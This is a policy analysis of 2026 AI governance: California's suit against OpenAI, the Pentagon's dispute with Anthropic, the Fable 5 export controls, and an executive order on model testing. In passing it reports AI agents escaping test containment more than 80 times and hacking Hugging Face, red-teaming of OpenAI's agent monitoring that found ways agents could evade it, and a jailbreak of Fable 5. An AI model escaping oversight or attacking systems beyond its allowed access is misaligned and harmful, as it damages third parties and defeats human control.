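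One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, later spent three weeks testing how well OpenAI monitored its own agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards.

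### From subpoena to lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded information, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

On 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena, Bonta sued the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company, OpenAI Group PBC. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. Bonta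 further accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure.

The suit relies on two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled the public fits it well. The public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. A judge will have to decide whether badly controlled software tests count as a public nuisance, which is less obvious than it would be for a factory polluting a river. The suit does not rely on California's SB 53, although the ban on "unlawful" practices may allow the state to use breaches of other laws.

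Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He is also asking for restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each per defendant, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. An order to change OpenAI's practices may matter more than either sum.

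OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. This supports Bonta's charge of poor transparency, though some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. He also says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this claim as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation.

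OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. His first point has some merit, since Anthropic's models had also hacked other companies during tests, but it does not address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its precautions.

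The case is at its earliest stage, and the state has yet to prove its allegations. In late November, Bonta was still explaining in his newsletter why he had filed it, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### What the 2025 agreement contributed

The agreement did not prevent the lawsuit, because Bonta's lawyers had included terms under which it would not affect either side's rights in any other litigation and the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". A negotiator who had less legal experience or was more eager for a deal could have given up some of those rights.

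The agreement also seems to have played little part in the case against OpenAI. The two laws Bonta invoked applied to the company before October 2025, and the complaint's opening summary does not mention the agreement. The agreement's safety terms were better suited to stopping a dangerous release than to preventing the attack on Hugging Face, which the agents carried out during a test. The committee oversees the development of models as well as their release, but the only drastic power the memorandum names is halting a release.

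The agreement may have helped Bonta's office get involved early. It entitled his staff to quarterly meetings with senior people at OpenAI, and he said they had been "engaged with this incident since the start". But OpenAI had also promised them timely information about its operations. If Bonta's account of the subpoenas is right, that promise did little to get the state information once it could be used against the company. METR's researchers, whom OpenAI had chosen to admit, apparently learned more about its monitoring than the state did with a legal order. This supports the argument that companies are more open with partners than with prosecutors, but METR had no power to make OpenAI change anything the researchers found.

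Bonta had publicly said that the agreement would ensure OpenAI prioritised safety, but he still sued the company within four months of learning that its agents had attacked another company. Critics of negotiated oversight worry that officials become reluctant to act against a company once they have made a deal with it, and this case is good evidence that they don't always.

This is only one case, and Bonta was in an unusually favourable position. An attorney general is primarily a prosecutor and, unlike a safety institute, doesn't need early access to a lab's next model to do the job. He was also enforcing general laws rather than the agreement. A suit over the agreement's own terms, such as the independence of the non-profit's board, would be a clearer test because he would have to argue that his own settlement had failed.

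Bonta did lose some leverage by making the agreement. Until October 2025, he could delay the restructuring, which OpenAI badly wanted, by withholding his consent. If the restructuring had still been pending in July 2026, he could have refused to clear it until the company accounted for all 80 incidents. Instead, he has to win a lawsuit that may take years. OpenAI's planned sale of shares could restore part of that leverage, because investors will want to know what a court might order the company to do.

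## The US government's two confrontations with Anthropic in 2026

California has to convince a judge before it can make OpenAI change anything, but the US federal government twice acted against Anthropic in 2026 and left the company to object afterwards. In February and March the Trump administration tried to shut Anthropic out of government work because of a dispute over a Pentagon contract. In June it forced the company to withdraw its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

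### The limits Anthropic wanted to keep

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest public account of the first dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

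Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two prohibited uses were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of blocking prohibited uses.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and lethal weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons.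 He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon had understandable reasons to object. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander can hardly wait for a supplier's approval mid-operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, based on media reports in the court record. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

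In this confrontation, Anthropic wanted to limit what the government did, the reverse of most bargains between governments and labs.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

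Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Congress created the "supply chain risk" label so the Pentagon could exclude suppliers whose products a hostile power might sabotage. No administration had applied it to an American company before. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

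### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) examines the parts that OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" as the starting point. For surveillance and autonomous weapons, the agreement refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies, so the Pentagon decides what the limits mean when it uses the model. Anthropic had wanted its own prohibitions that it could enforce.

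Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. On 2 March Altman announced amendments that bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement.

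Tillipman questions how much protection the amendments provide. If an analyst gives the model a broad task and it turns up information about particular Americans along the way, the Pentagon could say it had not intended to monitor them.

OpenAI's technical controls may matter more. The company says it will run the model only on cloud servers, keep control of access, and use its own filters to check that nobody crosses its limits. A filter can stop a forbidden use as it happens, but Anthropic's written limits could not. Nobody outside the talks knows whether the filter or the "any lawful use" clause would prevail if they conflicted. Altman told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the military whatever it wanted.

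That competition gave the Pentagon a good outside option. It could get different terms from another lab in an afternoon, although replacing Claude itself would take months. Tillipman cites reports that military commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it.

### How a buyer's power differs from a regulator's

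Anthropic never disputed that the government could buy from another company. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

Losing the 2025 agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year. The company estimated that the measures Trump and Hegseth announced could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least twenty times as much. Most of that loss would have come from other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic in alarm about their dealings with it.

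A regulator can impose costs like these on a company that sells nothing to the government, but it needs statutory authority and normally has to give reasons and let the company respond first. The administration used this kind of power to win a dispute over a purchase, without following a regulator's procedures. Telling a defence contractor to stop using Claude in its payroll department, for example, has nothing to do with what the military buys. Lin drew the same distinction when she held that the government had acted as a sovereign, not as a customer.

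Contracts are also a weak restraint on a government. According to Tillipman, a contract binds only those who signed it. A supplier that objects to a use must typically keep working and seek compensation later. It may be able to cancel the contract, but by then the military has already used the model. Americans who might be surveilled have no part in the negotiations, and their protection depends on how badly the government wants one company's product.

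### Other agencies went on working with Anthropic

Many agencies dropped Claude within days, including the Treasury and the State Department. Their attitude changed in April, after Lin suspended Trump's order and Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. According to news reports submitted to the court, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing to let agencies use Mythos, and NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it.

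The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was adopting Anthropic's newest model while the Pentagon's head called the company a threat to national security. Lin considered this evidence that officials did not believe their own warning, but they may have believed it and thought the model useful enough to justify the risk. Either way, the government's need for the model made a complete ban hard to sustain.

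### What the courts have decided

Hegseth had based his designation on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Suspends Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the first statute |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the designation under the second statute |
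| 27 August | California | Rules for Anthropic on almost every claim |
| 25 September | Washington | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |

The first statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The government's case in California rested on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government did not contest this. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company, partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

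Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found no sign that they had considered milder measures.

*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the second case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers anyone who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that this list describes hostile acts. The majority held that "manipulate" requires no bad motive, so the Act can cover a company that builds limits into its product, even for honourable reasons.

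The majority also answered the technical evidence that had persuaded Lin. It reasoned that even if Anthropic cannot alter a model it has delivered, the Pentagon will want newer ones, and the company decides through training how each of them behaves. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority wrote that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". This is a reasonable ground for buying from another company, but a weaker one for calling a supplier a security threat, because every lab trains its models.

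Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson also argued in her dissent that Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, which is the opposite of sabotage. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, and she was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's broader orders. The courts did disagree about why the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic. The majority in Washington believed it was for refusing a contract term, not for the company's public statements.

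Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a reason to exclude Claude from weapons systems, but not to forbid contractors from using it for unrelated work.

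On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still undecided when he wrote on 20 November.

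For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) describes it as still in effect. The threats did not get the Pentagon the unrestricted use of Claude it had asked for.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Before the second confrontation, officials were already worried about who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations due to receive the model, then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government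 asked. The NSA was already urging the administration to impose emergency export controls.

Fable 5, the version for the general public, used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to prevent users from accessing the model's hacking skills.

| Date in June and July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
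| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells officials that Amazon's researchers have found a jailbreak |
| 12 June, daytime | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models |
| 12 June, just after 5 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, by 10 p.m. | Anthropic shuts off both models worldwide |
| 14 June | Anthropic's senior engineers are in Washington for talks |
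| 16 June | The talks end with the controls still in place |
| 26 June | The department lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

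The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. An unnamed official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes another official accusing the company of recklessness. A source close to Anthropic told Fox that the first call contained no technical details, only a demand to take the model down, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts may be partly right, because Amodei reportedly argued on the phone that the jailbreak was narrow, and an alarmed official could easily have heard that as a refusal.

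### The warning from Amazon

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, having put in at least $13 billion. It was also among the first companies given Mythos to find flaws in their own software. But Amazon also develops competing AI models, so it could gain customers if Fable 5 became unavailable.

There is no good evidence that Amazon was trying to hurt a competitor. Its researchers told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy raised it with the White House during a call about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that he was worried about every lab's models. A shutdown also threatened the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic. By one account in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

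The conflict of interest still matters because the dispute was about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic accepted that the jailbreak existed but said it had exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. When a competitor reports a flaw and the developer says it is harmless, officials need an independent judgement of its severity.

### A licence requirement for one company

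The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security has often sent such letters to makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, usually about named customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says such letters are not new but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

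Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the legal basis. One law lets the department place temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm identifies several weaknesses:

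- The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology.
- Fable 5's users never received the model. They sent requests to Anthropic's computers, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export.
- Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not yet have that power.
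- The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

The department's concern was plausible, since a foreign intelligence service would want a model that can break into computers. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. The department lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, long before most such lawsuits produce a ruling. A government can therefore get much of what it wants from an order that a court might strike down.

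Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, testified about the letter at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports him as saying that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but the order that took Fable 5 away from its users did not need their approval. White House and Treasury officials had joined the calls to Anthropic, so more than one department took part in the decision, but their involvement was not a formal review by experts.

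Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had warned the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had carried out that evaluation, he said the job belonged to CAISI, which is part of the same department. Members of both parties asked whether the bureau should write general rules instead. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

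### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 30 June names three commitments, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic gave more detail in its announcement.

| What Anthropic agreed to do | Where it is public | How the government could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Look for security risks and address them | Lutnick's letter | By imposing the licence requirement again |
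| Work with the government on standards for current and future releases | Lutnick's letter | The same |
| Report malicious activity | Lutnick's letter | The same |
| Let the government test frontier models before release | Anthropic's announcement | Unclear |
| Share information about jailbreaks quickly | Anthropic's announcement | Unclear |
| Set aside computing power for joint research | Anthropic's announcement | Unclear |

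The public can read these headings but not the specific terms. For example, nobody outside the talks knows how soon Anthropic must report an attack or what counts as one. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company breaks its commitments or if "circumstances change". He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

The agreement therefore lacks the middle steps of an enforcement pyramid, such as a fine for filing a report a week late. A court could do little to enforce commitments whose terms are secret, and Anthropic's customers have no rights under them.

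Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Its testers may well be right, but they work for the department that had imposed the controls and needed a reason to lift them. Publishing the tests would make their conclusion more convincing.

### The case that the pressure worked

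In 18 days, the US government got a safety fix, a promise of early access to future models and regular information about misuse. Britain's AI Security Institute, after three years of work, has no legal right to any of these.

Anthropic shut its models off within five hours of receiving the letter, although it publicly disagreed with the order. In February it had refused to give in to a threat that might have cost it billions. The June letter carried criminal penalties and took effect at once. It also came shortly after the company had raised $65 billion and filed to go public. The demand was also easier to accept because Anthropic could repair a security flaw without giving up a principle. Since the company warns others about dangerous AI, it could hardly argue that its own safeguards didn't matter.

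Other labs paid attention, and the implicit threat behind the voluntary process in Trump's June executive order had become credible. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of approved customers. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

It is less certain how much safer anyone became. Spencer Fane reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, could reproduce what the Amazon researchers had done. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If they were right, the loss of Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers and deprived people of a good tool for defending their systems. The new filter targets one technique, and there will be others. Officials had reportedly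 asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no lab can build yet.

### The case that companies learned to please officials

Anthropic had no published standard to consult on how serious a jailbreak must be before the government shuts off a model, and the agreement of 30 June did not create one. A lab in this position can reduce its risk of a shutdown by making its models safer, but also by staying on good terms with the officials who decide.

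Some details of the episode support this view. A policy expert quoted by Fox Business called the affair a lesson in "government messaging 101". Lutnick addressed his final letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, instead of Amodei, whom the administration had repeatedly attacked. Spencer Fane takes this as a sign that the two sides had settled the dispute by bypassing the person at its centre. Sacks denied that the controls were connected to the Pentagon dispute, and the jailbreak was real, so there is no proof that officials were punishing the company. But without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the administration can show whether the company was treated worse than another lab would have been.

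Labs may also become less willing to report problems. Suppose a model earns its developer $20 million a day, so an 18-day shutdown would cost $360 million. If the lab sees a 5% chance that reporting a minor flaw to the government will lead to such a shutdown, each report has an expected cost of $18 million. Its engineers could fix the flaw without reporting it for much less. If published criteria ruled out shutdowns for minor flaws, the expected cost of reporting them would almost disappear.

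The strongest evidence that obeying the government can conflict with safety came in September, when Anthropic apparently agreed to the White House's request to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, although this meant less outside testing before release. But the company has also opposed the government, criticising the June order on the day it arrived and continuing to sue the Pentagon throughout the summer.

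The evidence that the government had the power to force a fix is stronger than the evidence that it used that power well. Officials learned of a real flaw through a tip, acted fast and got it fixed. But Anthropic says it was willing to fix the flaw, and if that is true, a two-week deadline might have produced the same filter without a shutdown. The administration's choice makes sense only if the jailbreak was too dangerous to leave in place for those two weeks, and officials have never published the evidence for that.

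### Rules for the next emergency

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes keeping the government's power to restrict models but limiting its use. The government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, along with how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. CAISI would assess the danger, and the export bureau could act only on CAISI's written finding. Congress would receive the evidence within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

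The 30-day limit would not have helped Anthropic, whose models were back within 30 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because it would have required someone to decide on 12 June whether this jailbreak was worse than what other models already allowed. CAISI would need more money and staff to make such a finding in a day. The Atlantic Council also recognises that labs may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can lead to a shutdown. It therefore recommends that the thresholds for a review not depend on voluntary disclosures.

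Someone also has to define how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is working on a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, modelled on the one security experts use for software flaws. These companies know the subject better than most officials do, but they all sell AI models, and a lenient scale would protect them all from the next letter.

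## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished testing framework

Ten days before the Commerce Department sent its letter about Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites labs to let the government examine their most capable models early. He had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May 2026, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Someone had leaked a draft, so outsiders can compare the text before and after people objected to it, which they can seldom do with a bargain between a government and labs.

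### The call that stopped the signing

The White House cancelled an Oval Office event with the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), an account by two law scholars, reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI and crypto czar, had called Trump that morning. One official said Sacks did so "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Sacks reportedly passed on a worry from some in the industry that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. Another source said he "just hates regulation".

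Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that wanted Trump to sign the order. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures from Trump's political movement had urged him to go further and make testing of advanced models mandatory.

The labs' role is less clear. Frazier and Rozenshtein do not name any company that asked Sacks to call, and they refer to people "supposedly speaking for AI labs". The executives on their way to the ceremony were at least willing to appear beside the president as he signed. The labs also had reasons to want an order. In *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the law firm Morrison Foerster points out that a lab that takes part early may influence who else gets its models and win credibility with national security agencies. An order could also make government access somewhat more predictable.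 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had called the alternative, in which officials get access through back channels on terms set case by case, "opaque and essentially lawless".

### What changed in twelve days

Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. The table compares it with the leaked draft.

| Subject | Draft for 21 May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
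| Review window | 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Licensing | Disclaimed | Disclaimed in the same words |
| Threshold for review | Classified benchmarks led by the NSA | The same, with the NSA's director deciding |
| Early users | Government helps choose them | Government helps choose them |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Led by the Treasury | Led by the Treasury |

The main visible change was the shorter window. The draft already contained the disclaimer that the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so the disclaimer was not a concession to Sacks.

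Observers disagreed about who had won. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the shorter window "the AI industry's latest victory". *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, from the law firm Linklaters, also found the order friendlier to industry than the leaked drafts had suggested. But *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, suggests that Sacks won a delay and "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

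BGR's reading fits most of the table, and even the cut from 90 days to 30 may be a smaller change than it looks. The draft's 90 days appear to have covered the whole period before public release. The order's 30 days end when the developer gives the model to its first outside users, and the order doesn't limit how long those users may have it before the public does. If they had it for 60 days, the public would still wait 90 days in total.

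There was also a practical argument about how many models the government could review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that labs had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, 90-day reviews would put six models under examination at once, and 30-day reviews only two. Testers would have no more time per model, because one team could give each model 15 days of its full attention under either schedule. But the shorter window leaves the government less time for repairs. If a model exposes a flaw in software that hospitals use, somebody has to write and install a fix, and extra testers can't speed that up much.

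The length of the window should hardly have mattered to the labs if they were really free to refuse the review. The objection makes more sense if people in the industry expected refusal to be difficult, and they had good reason to, as Anthropic found out on 12 June.

The episode is good evidence of influence over a rule's content but weak evidence of regulatory capture. An official with no stake in any lab could also have wanted a shorter window, because a three-month delay matters when American labs are racing Chinese ones. But the White House has not explained why it chose 30 days, and no public record shows who proposed the number. The objections also did not stop the order. By 24 May, three days after the cancelled ceremony, officials had another draft, which included a discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal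 authority.

### How the review is supposed to work

The process starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), assigns the benchmark's design to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting officials from the White House, CISA and the Pentagon.

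A developer can then ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect the company's secrets and limit what officials may do with the model.

After that the model goes to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. This is meant to let a bank or an electricity company use the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before criminals get the same tool. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should have easier access to such models.

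The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to collect reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. Its information sharing relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability. When the programme started, that protection was due to lapse on 30 September unless Congress extended it, and an official admitted that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without an extension. Congress therefore had some leverage over GOLD EAGLE, as Parliament had over the East India Company when its charter was about to expire, but the testing framework has no comparable deadline.

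The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was only mediocre at hacking would not qualify for this review. The order also doesn't say what officials should do if they conclude that a model is too dangerous to release. It creates no rights enforceable in court, so a hospital that the government leaves off the list of partners cannot use the order to challenge the decision.

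### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was ready to launch its GPT-5.6 models in late June, more than a month before the government finished the framework. It had planned to release them to everyone, but on 26 June it gave them only to a small group of customers. Sam Altman said publicly that this was "at the request of the US government".

OpenAI complied with the request, saying this was the best way to reach a wider release. But *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, reports the company's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and the models went on general release the next day, 13 days after the preview.

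OpenAI said it had shared the names of its first customers with the government, which could mean only that officials knew who they were, but RANE says the government vetted them. Records that the government later described in court support RANE's account. They include messages to labs about which partners officials had "cleared" for early access, and the first is dated 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview. That message may have concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5 instead, since approved American organisations regained access to it on 26 June. In either case, officials were approving individual customers five weeks before there was a written framework for doing so.

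The government has not published what it learned about GPT-5.6 in those 13 days, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Agents running on one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. A benchmark of hacking ability could have shown that the model was capable of such an attack, but not that OpenAI was failing to contain its own tests.

### The framework that only companies have seen

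Officials negotiated the framework with the companies it would apply to. By 2 July the two sides were discussing voluntary standards for new models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). On 3 August a White House official said the framework was final. When asked what it contained, the official said that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

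Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington the next day to go over the text, as Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Her sources called the text the "current draft", so the companies may still have hoped to change it. The only version the government has since listed is dated 31 July, before the meeting.

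Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes authoritarian government, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish it (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request, which The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement between the two sides. On 30 October the government still refused to release any of the records it had found.

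Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list, which runs to 60 pages of records.

| Record | Pages | Reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, the 2015 law on sharing cyber information, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order of 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
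| 28 messages to labs about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

No published version had appeared by early December 2026, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

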